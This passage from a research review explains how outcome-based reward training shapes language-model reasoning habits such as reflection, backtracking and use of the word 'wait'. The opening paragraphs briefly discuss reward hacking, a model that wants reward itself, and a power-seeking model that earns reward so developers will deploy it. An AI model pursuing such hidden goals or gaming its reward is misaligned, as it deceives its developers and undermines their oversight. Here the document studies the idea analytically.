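*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a model's motives. Mallen and Shlegeris use "cognitive patterns" to mean computations inside an AI that influence what it does. They propose that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. They make predictions by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding agent, the diagram might show how a pattern affects the number of tests passed, how that number affects the reward, and how the reward affects the pattern's influence after training.

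Several different motives can earn the same reward. One AI might want reward itself. Another might want long-term power and earn reward so that its developers will deploy it. A third might have a collection of habits, each suited to one part of the reward. All three would behave the same way in training, so influences other than reward decide which becomes common. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that these include how often the motive appears after pretraining, how simple it is, and how much reasoning it requires. They also point out that many current models probably finish training without learning to cheat in ways that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might be their main cause.

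*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses equations to express this idea and analyzes when reward training will produce a reward-seeker. The term loosely means a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. A model could instead learn what works in each training environment without reasoning about reward. The average reward in an environment has the same form as R above, with p as the probability of reward-seeking reasoning.

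In this model, S1 and S0 also change during training. The post describes the race between the two approaches with three quantities:

- The skill gap is how much better reward-seeking answers score at the start.
- Learnability is how fast each kind of answer improves with practice. An approach the model uses more often gets more practice.
- Transfer is how far progress in one environment carries over to others. Both the tendency to think about reward and the skills themselves can transfer.

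In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy if it starts with a higher score than local habits and their scores do not catch up too quickly. It can also become dominant without a higher starting score if it improves much faster. If the model rarely uses reward-seeking at first, local habits will often reach the same score before reward-seeking has become common.

Training in more environments can make a rare reward-seeking strategy common. Suppose that in every environment reward-seeking answers score 0.6 and ordinary ones score 0.4 at first, but ordinary habits improve and halve the gap every ten steps. Suppose also that the tendency to think about reward transfers completely between environments, so the updates from all of them add up, while ordinary skills do not transfer. Under the plain-gradient rule, reward-seeking that starts at 1% needs at least 38 environments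 to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.1% it needs about 350, and if it starts at 0.01% it needs about 3,500.

The post calls this minimum number of environments the critical diversity. In its simulations, too, critical diversity rises as reward-seeking becomes rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern persists when the environments differ and transfer depends on how similar they are. These simulations still assume that reward-seeking helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skills, so they do not show that either is true.

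The author lists other unrealistic assumptions. The model classifies every answer as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking approach. If it did help, reward-seeking would prevail more easily. The model also assumes training on all environments at once, although the author found similar results when the environments were introduced in order of difficulty.

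One commenter wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in every environment, training might improve that skill without ever developing the extra reasoning. But a single approach that works everywhere could also be easier to learn than many separate habits, so including this difficulty could change the result in either direction. Another commenter argued that the post merges the question of whether an AI plans ahead with the separate question of whether it treats the reward process as something it can influence.

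The third objection, and the most important for reasoning strategies, is that arithmetic also transfers well between environments, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. One respondent agreed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want are probably general in the same way. The equations therefore apply to checking and backtracking as well as they do to reward seeking, and they predict that training on varied tasks favours any general strategy that transfers better than local tricks. This prediction needs experiments, and the author proposes building language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer directly.

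### Proofs about learning from outcome reward

The models so far start with complete strategies and show which one spreads. A harder question is whether rewarding only final answers can teach a model to carry out a computation step by step. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that it can in a simplified setting. Most language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, and the proof covers a very small one with a single layer.

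The task has two separate chains of n points each. The input lists the links of both chains in any order, followed by a starting point, and the model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write other points first, and it stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, whatever route the model took. If the model must answer immediately, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for chains of every length, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. If it can write intermediate points first, one layer is enough.

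A model can earn high reward by following the links forward one at a time, which is the efficient solution, or by wandering back and forth along the correct chain for any number of steps before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still leads the small transformer to step forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The training time grows roughly with the square of the chain length, and the method then works from any starting point, including ones absent from training.

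The proof assumes that, before training, the model is already more likely to step forwards than backwards by a fixed margin and has some chance of jumping to the other chain. Reward therefore strengthens an existing preference until it becomes a reliable procedure. The proof also assumes that training uses exact averages instead of sampled answers and changes only part of the network, and that the model can write only points. In experiments, the result held without most of these simplifications.

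The training problems matter as much as the starting model. For the model to learn, a fixed share of them must start within a few steps of the end of a chain. If every problem starts at a distance from the end that grows in proportion to the chain's length, the model barely changes, even when training time grows exponentially with that length.

This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it has a 10% chance of such a jump at each step. It then completes 5 steps without a jump 59% of the time, but 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. On long problems, its success rate is therefore close to 50% whether or not it took a good step early on, so S1 − S0 for a single good step is almost zero in the simple model. On short problems, a good step raises the success rate noticeably, so the model can learn to take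 such steps, which then lets it solve longer problems.

The proof also assumes that no training problems are of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof, because their experiments succeeded when they included such problems.

One experiment tested the role of easy problems in training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters. The task was to find the value of a variable in a system of equations, and the reward depended on the final answer and its format. When trained only on problems at difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. When trained on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. A mix that stopped at difficulty 10 still gave 91.6%, but very easy problems alone were not enough for the model to do well at difficulty 15.

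In one version of the task, the equations formed a single chain. Another language model examined 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to this version and classified 98 as tracing the chain back from the unknown variable before calculating the values forwards, although the reward did not require any particular method.

In Chen, Li and Zou's theory, success also depends on the starting model. They treat reasoning as two choices, first of a pattern and then of an answer, and prove that reward training can settle on the pattern with the highest success rate. A model that already reasons well settles on it quickly, but a weaker one can get stuck for a long time because it has to learn which pattern to choose while still learning to carry the patterns out. Fine-tuning on good example solutions beforehand shortens this delay.

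## Where reflection and backtracking come from

Reward training starts by selecting from what a model already writes, so where DeepSeek-R1-Zero's re-checks came from depends on what its starting model did before any reward training. Within three months of DeepSeek's release, three teams had looked for reflection in models with no reward training. Later work traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many models.

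### Reflection before any reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, sampled base models from several developers. They drew eight answers to each of 500 MATH questions at each of ten temperatures, which gave 40,000 answers per model. They searched the answers for phrases that suggest a re-check, such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again". They ignored "wait", because a base model can ramble and write it without checking anything.

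Liu and colleagues found such phrases in every model family they tested except Meta's Llama 3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models used them most. Most small-scale attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero had started from Qwen2.5 models, so the "aha moments" those projects reported may have been present before reinforcement learning began.

This pilot study left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. A follow-up by the same team, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested it on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own prompt. This time the team combined two detectors of self-reflection, because each makes mistakes. A search for 15 phrases wrongly flagged an answer for an instruction to increase a number "and check again", which was just the next step of its method. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as a judge, wrongly flagged an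 answer that only moved from one multiple of 4 to the next. The team counted a question if at least one of its eight answers contained self-reflection.

DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what Liu and colleagues call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In answering a question about Pascal's triangle, for example, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with reward, reflected more often on the same questions. Reward training therefore made reflection more common in this model but did not introduce it.

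The follow-up also shows how hard it is to establish that a model never reflects. The pilot study had found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, but the follow-up used a different list of phrases and found that Llama models often wrote "think again".

### Self-correction during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, looked earlier in training for the ability to correct errors. The researchers used 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint a problem with a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait,", and let the model continue. In one version of the test another model had planted the error, and in the other the model had made it itself.

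The six problem sets covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, giving 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a problem set. Models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 pairings and from at least one of their own errors in 154. Because one success in a whole problem set was enough for a pairing to count, the trend is better evidence. Accuracy on planted errors rose steadily with the amount of pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of computation averaged 0.76. About 5% of the way through pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model was already writing "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

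The models had more trouble with their own errors, partly because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. On GSM8K, the amount of pretraining had a correlation of 0.75 with how often models pointed out their own errors, but only 0.26 with their accuracy.

The researchers also tested the models without the added "Wait," because it might have caused the corrections. The models still recovered from planted errors more often as pretraining went on, but usually without mentioning the error. With "Wait," they acknowledged the error more often, and when they did, they were about as accurate as when the prompt included an admission of a mistake.

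*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* counts every correct answer in this test as reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. Its measure of open acknowledgement is stricter. When checked against human labels, the automated classifier was right in at least 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed between a quarter and two-fifths of real cases. Training a model to predict text is therefore enough to give it some ability to correct mistakes. The experiment does not measure how often a model would look for mistakes unprompted.

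### Qwen and Llama on the Countdown game

If existing habits matter, two models with different habits should respond differently to the same reward training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

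The researchers trained both models for 250 steps with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO was developed. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right layout earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini then counted four behaviours in the models' answers:

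- Verification is checking a result against what the problem requires.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach that has failed and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides 75.

Before reward training, Qwen showed all four reasoning behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama did little of either throughout.

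Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using backtracking alone, backtracking and one other behaviour, or all four behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reward training.

Priming also makes a model write longer answers, and the extra length alone might help. As controls, the researchers primed Llama with empty reasoning and with meaningless placeholder text as long as the real solutions. They also primed it with solutions that showed all four behaviours but reached the wrong answer.

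| Llama's training before the rewards | Countdown result after reward training |
|---|---|
| None added | About 30% |
| Empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Correct solutions with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| Wrong solutions with all four behaviours | The same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical web pages rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical web pages with few of them | Limited improvement |

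Priming with wrong solutions worked as well as priming with correct ones because reward training supplies the information about which answers are right. Before priming, Llama lacked a variety of methods for reward training to select from. In the one-strategy model, priming raised p, the share of answers that use the strategy, and reward training then acted on the difference in success rate between answers that used it and answers that didn't.

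When priming had given Llama all four behaviours, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the latter two persisted when the researchers paired it with backtracking alone. Whether training preserves a strategy can therefore depend on which other strategies the model starts with.

The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether more general data would work. The researchers found that verification and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web pages. They sorted pages by whether they showed the four behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite each page as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from either the set with the behaviours or the set without them. They told the rewriting model to include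 the behaviours in one set only, so it may have added some that were not in the original pages.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's habits affect how much it gains from reward training, at least on a game solved mostly by retrying. They are weaker evidence that the habits are necessary. Llama wrote about 256,000 answers in training (four for each of 256 questions per step), a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total, so it might have found a very rare strategy with longer training. The experiments also can't show the effect of verification alone, because every primed model had also learned backtracking.

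How much a model gains from reward training depends on its knowledge as well as its reasoning habits. When Liu and colleagues applied reward training to Llama-3.2-3B, its average score on five mathematics tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. They then gave the same base model extra pretraining on mathematical text and question-and-answer pairs, which they had not selected for reflection. That version scored 0.1% before reward training and 20.7% after it.

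### The history of the word "wait"

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) measured how often 120 released or fully trained models used "wait", the best-known reflection marker, in their solutions to a standard set of 500 MATH problems. It counted the word regardless of spelling or punctuation and treated a rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens as near absence.

Eighteen zero-RL runs, covering nine base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, started from models whose outputs lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. In one of the researchers' own runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 16.9% to 76.0% accuracy without writing "wait" once in 967,101 tokens.

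The accuracy gains partly reflect how the researchers prompted the base models. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the same 500 problems when given only the question, and none when given DeepSeek's prompt. Some of the 42.9 points may therefore reflect ability that a badly matched prompt had hidden, but either way the models reached their final accuracy without the word.

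Kou and colleagues counted a released model only if, in their tests, it reached at least half its published accuracy and had fewer than 20% of its answers cut off. They added this rule after some models scored far below their published results. Without it, the count is 22 of 23.

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reward training, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often, and most uses were real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." With the same method, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base still used the word at a rate below the threshold. The researchers suspect that the smaller base model had a latent tendency to use the word, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning text.

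Most other models learned to write "wait" from their training data. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on worked reasoning, starting from base models that did not use the word, 13 then used it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The change can be traced more closely in OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo 2, because its developers released checkpoints from each training stage. Its 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included examples of worked reasoning.

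| Model and training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | Below 0.01 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | Below 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on worked reasoning | Below 0.01 | 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B (from Xiaomi), zero-RL | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, reward training after fine-tuning | 4.52 | 4.23 |

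Reward training increased the use of "wait" in OLMo-3 and MiMo, whose base models already used the word, but this effect depended on the details of training. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from a reference model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value at the same step in the OLMo-3 developers' run.

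Reward training can also remove the word "Wait". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences began with "Wait,", and predicted that reward training would make the word more common. After fine-tuning, the model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also almost disappeared with a much higher length limit, so the drop probably wasn't just a result of training favouring shorter answers, even though nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the original limit.

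This looks like the opposite of Gandhi and colleagues' result, where reward training kept the backtracking that priming had added. The results may differ because backtracking is useful in Countdown, while the word "wait" seems to have been unnecessary here. A copy of the model trained on examples with "Next," in place of "wait" ended with nearly the same accuracy.

### Missing words and missing checks

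The models in the 17 runs without "wait" may still have checked their reasoning. Several started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which already wrote "recheck" and "try again" in the pilot study. A model can also check its work without using words like these. Early in its Countdown training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures.

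To see whether other markers had replaced "wait", Kou and colleagues searched for expressions such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, almost all the sentence openers that matched their list were "however", which often introduces a contrast rather than a re-check. This makes it less likely that the model had simply replaced "wait" with another marker. As the researchers acknowledge, though, a model can reflect without using any word on their list. The search would miss, for example, a model that substitutes its answer back into the equation without comment.

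Counting uses of "wait" can also overstate reflection, because the word does not always introduce a check. In samples from OLMo-3, a panel of ten annotators with doctoral-level training judged 2 of 27 uses from pretraining to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from mid-training. Applying those proportions to the overall rates suggests that reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to about 2.2 per 1,000 tokens. The samples are small, but they support the conclusion that reflective use became common during mid-training.

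Another language model can look for checks that have no marker, but such judges are not always reliable. Kou and colleagues had the panel label 60 sentences, some written before OLMo-3's reward training and some late in it, without knowing the judges' labels. Weighted to represent all the sentences, the panel's labels showed the share containing a revision rising from 1.3% before training to 15.9% late in training. A small Qwen judge showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% on the same sentences, because it labeled revisions in the earlier text that the panel did not. A second judge, from OpenAI, roughly matched the panel. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on word counts.

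This comparison did not test GPT-4o-mini as a judge, but its result is a reason to be cautious about Gandhi and colleagues' counts of the four behaviours. Their main finding is more secure because it depends on whether Countdown answers were correct.

The OLMo-3 comparison shows the stage of training at which "wait" became more common, but not which documents caused the increase. Mid-training also raised the model's accuracy on the 500 problems from 0.1% to 35.7%. A model that can hardly attempt a problem has little opportunity to question its own solution, so some of the increase may have come from greater ability. The fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence that a model can learn to use the word from examples.

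In their zero-RL runs, Kou and colleagues trained models on English mathematics. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and larger models may behave differently. A 2026 report describes self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter zero-RL run, but Kou and colleagues point out that it does not give how often the base model wrote "wait" before RL.

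### What "arise" can mean

A claim that reflection arose during reward training may mean that training created it. That would require a starting model that never reflected, and sampling cannot prove that a model never reflects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began using "wait" much more often late in training, which seemed new until Liu and colleagues found the word in outputs from DeepSeek-V3-Base. General-Reasoner comes closest to showing that training created reflection, but its base model had already written the word once.

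The claim may instead mean that reward training made reflection frequent, which fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Llama after priming. How frequent a behavior becomes depends on the training method, as the two OLMo-3 runs show.

Reward training can also give an existing habit a new use. Kou and colleagues tested this by taking the correct opening steps of a solution, making a copy with one arithmetic error, and recording whether OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reward training, it did so after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better signal of an error, although the model also used it more often when nothing was wrong, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which it wrote late in training.

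The pilot study describes a similar change in Countdown. A Qwen base model already retried failed combinations, but many of its retries didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that reward training turned this superficial reflection into reflection that reached correct answers.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) proposes why models might need reward to learn reflection and backtracking. It treats reasoning as a cycle in which a model writes a candidate answer and then decides whether to stop or try again. The paper proves that, in this framework, the reward signal trains both the writing and the deciding in a balanced way, while the signal it associates with fine-tuning on examples does not. It concludes that models fine-tuned on examples lack genuine self-reflection.

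That conclusion is too strong if self-reflection includes any correction of one's own errors, because Essential AI's checkpoints corrected some of their own errors after training only to predict text. It is more plausible as a claim about judgement, because examples can teach a model to write a re-check, but reward may be better at teaching it when to write one.

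## Whether the strategies themselves raise accuracy

Reward training can spread a strategy because of its usefulness only if the strategy raises accuracy. The tests on OLMo-3 suggest that reward training makes a model better at choosing when to re-check its work, but this raises accuracy only if some re-checks turn wrong answers into right ones. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing answers with and without reflection, forcing or forbidding reflection, and giving a base model some of the word choices of its reward-trained version.

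### Why reflective answers look worse

Useful reflection can look harmful if a model reflects more on hard questions, as the earlier example showed. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output used more conversational, self-questioning language on harder problems. In Countdown, the models also became less certain of their own sentences as the problems got harder.

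Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but an attempt that has gone wrong is still more likely to contain a re-check. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 80 attempts it makes no early mistake, never re-checks, and gets 72 right. In the other 20 it makes an early mistake. The mistake prompts a re-check in ten of these, and four of those ten end up right. The ten without a re-check all end up wrong. Attempts with a re-check are right 40% of the time and those without one are right 80% of the time, even though re-checking raised the number of right answers from 72 to 76.

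On average, GRPO updates the model in the right direction in this case. The average reward is 0.76. Attempts with a re-check fall 0.36 below that average, and attempts that carry on after a slip fall 0.76 below it. Training therefore penalizes carrying on more heavily, which makes a re-check more likely at that point.

Researchers can avoid the problem by rerunning a model from the same point in an answer with one change, so that any earlier mistakes stay the same. The result applies only to that change. For example, forcing the model to re-check its work at fixed places measures the effect of re-checks only at those places, and banning a word measures only the effect of removing that word.

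### Changes of plan within an answer

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million answers for shifts, meaning points where a model changes its plan. An answer had to contain a phrase such as "wait", "hold on" or "I misread", and GPT-4o had to judge that the model then made a real change, such as dropping its first hypothesis or switching from completing the square to factoring. In doubtful cases they recorded no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test answers, although pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

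The researchers used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way on a grid. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics only. They tested each model every 50 training steps, sampling eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures.

Only 6.3% of all answers contained a shift. In mathematics, these answers were right much less often:

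| Model | Answers with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Difference, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −5.3 points |

The last column comes from a regression that compares answers to the same problem and adjusts for temperature. This removes more than half of each gap, so much of the apparent harm comes from which problems lead to shifts. The rest may be real harm, or models may change plan after going wrong, as in the example of 100 attempts.

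In crosswords, answers with a shift were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant when comparing answers to the same clue. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles with or without a shift. Most of the small model's shifts occurred in those puzzles, so its lower overall accuracy with a shift (2.6%, against 16.4% without) is weak evidence about the effect of reflection.

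Shifts did not become more helpful later in training. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha moments" under a stricter definition. Earlier versions of the model had to have mostly failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and answers with a shift now had to be correct more often than average. Even with lenient thresholds, only 92 of 16,000 pairs of a mathematics problem and a training step qualified at the highest temperature.

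These results may not carry over to models that reason at length. Answers to mathematics problems could be at most 750 tokens long, compared with 32,768 or more for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a model that changed its method halfway through might not have had room to finish. The prompt also told the model to try again if it found an error, so the shifts were not entirely spontaneous.

The researchers then triggered reconsideration themselves by querying the model again after it had answered, with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. Accuracy rose by less than half a point in crosswords and hardly at all in Rush Hour.

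The instruction helped most when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Across three wordings of the instruction, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, after adjusting for the problem and whether the first answer was correct. But the model's own shifts did not reliably help, even in the most uncertain fifth of its answers.

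d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call the benefit of triggered reconsideration reliable, but it depended on the model. In smaller tests on mathematics, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and fell by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B, which spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. All the wordings asked the model to reconsider, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that request from the effect of having more room to work.

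### Banning the words of reflection

Other researchers have tried to remove reflection. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) introduced NoWait, a method that prevents a model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) write in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* that NoWait shortened answers while keeping or improving accuracy. They tested the same idea with a longer list of words and added controls.

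They used two models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each step, their software set the probability of any token that would complete a banned word to zero. The list included "wait", "oops" and "maybe", but also "I", "we" and "let". Accuracy with a single attempt changed as follows:

| Test | 1.5B, no ban | 1.5B, with ban | 7B, no ban | 7B, with ban |
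|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 78.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 15.1% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.4% |

The ban raised accuracy slightly on the general tests and lowered it in three of the four mathematics comparisons. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the changes there are uncertain. Answers could have at most 4,096 tokens, which may have favoured anything that shortened them.

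As a control, the researchers banned either ordinary words, such as "small", "next" and "total", or words about as frequent as the reflective ones, such as "wait" and "maybe". In every comparison, accuracy was lower with the control words banned than with the reflective words banned.

The models often kept reflecting without the banned words. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer contained any checking or reconsideration. Almost all of the larger model's reflective answers to GSM8K questions stayed reflective under the ban. In one answer, it wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding. Rereading the problem", and then corrected its solution.

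The researchers also tried telling the models to write formally and avoid the listed words. On MMLU-Pro, this sometimes made "wait" more common. On GSM8K, it made many of the larger model's answers unreflective, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%. The drop may have come from the extra instruction rather than the loss of reflection, because accuracy also fell to 87.6% when the forbidden words were random.

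Blocking re-checks selectively can preserve the useful ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines re-checks that only confirm what the model has already written. Models usually give the first word of such a re-check a lower probability than that of other reflections. Blocking "wait" only where its probability was low, up to about 0.3, shortened answers and kept accuracy about the same.

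### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

A more drastic intervention is to cut the reasoning short or leave it out. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, defined two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the model's answer depends on the text before it. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its original final answer. If the full reasoning has T tokens, then

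CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.53 between 10% and 90%, and about 0.01 between 80% and 90%. A CIR near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer early in the reasoning as at the end.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether the reasoning leads to an answer by itself. The researchers delete the final answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

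The researchers trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including logic puzzles, matrix manipulation and geometry, and rewarded only the final answer. During training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Reasoning can be useful even when CIR is low. If a model reaches its answer in the first tenth of the text and spends the rest checking it, cutting the text after that point makes little difference, so CIR is low even though the first tenth was essential. The researchers therefore also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well, with final accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason scored about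 18 points higher. Reasoning therefore helped on only some tasks, and this comparison does not show how much checking or backtracking contributed.

Making answers depend more on the reasoning does not necessarily make them more accurate. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added CIR or SR to the reward, both measures generally rose, but accuracy stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning before reward training raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been close to zero. With enough examples, final accuracy on those tasks also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%, perhaps because the model learned new methods from the examples.

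Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, point out that cutting reasoning short also removes information, so a high CIR may reflect missing facts rather than reliance on the steps. They instead shuffle the lines of the reasoning and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. In experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, reasoning averaged 1,890 tokens with the ordinary reward and 316 when CIR was added to it. On five kinds of puzzle not seen in training, accuracy was 41.8% with the ordinary reward, 34.2% with CIR and 46.8% with the shuffling measure. Models trained with the shuffling measure were also more easily swayed by wrong hints, possibly because they relied more on whatever their reasoning contained.

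### Borrowing a trained model's choices

On tasks where reasoning matters, researchers can ask which parts of it account for the improvement from reward training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) directly to Qwen3-4B-Base. They tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3, and usually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

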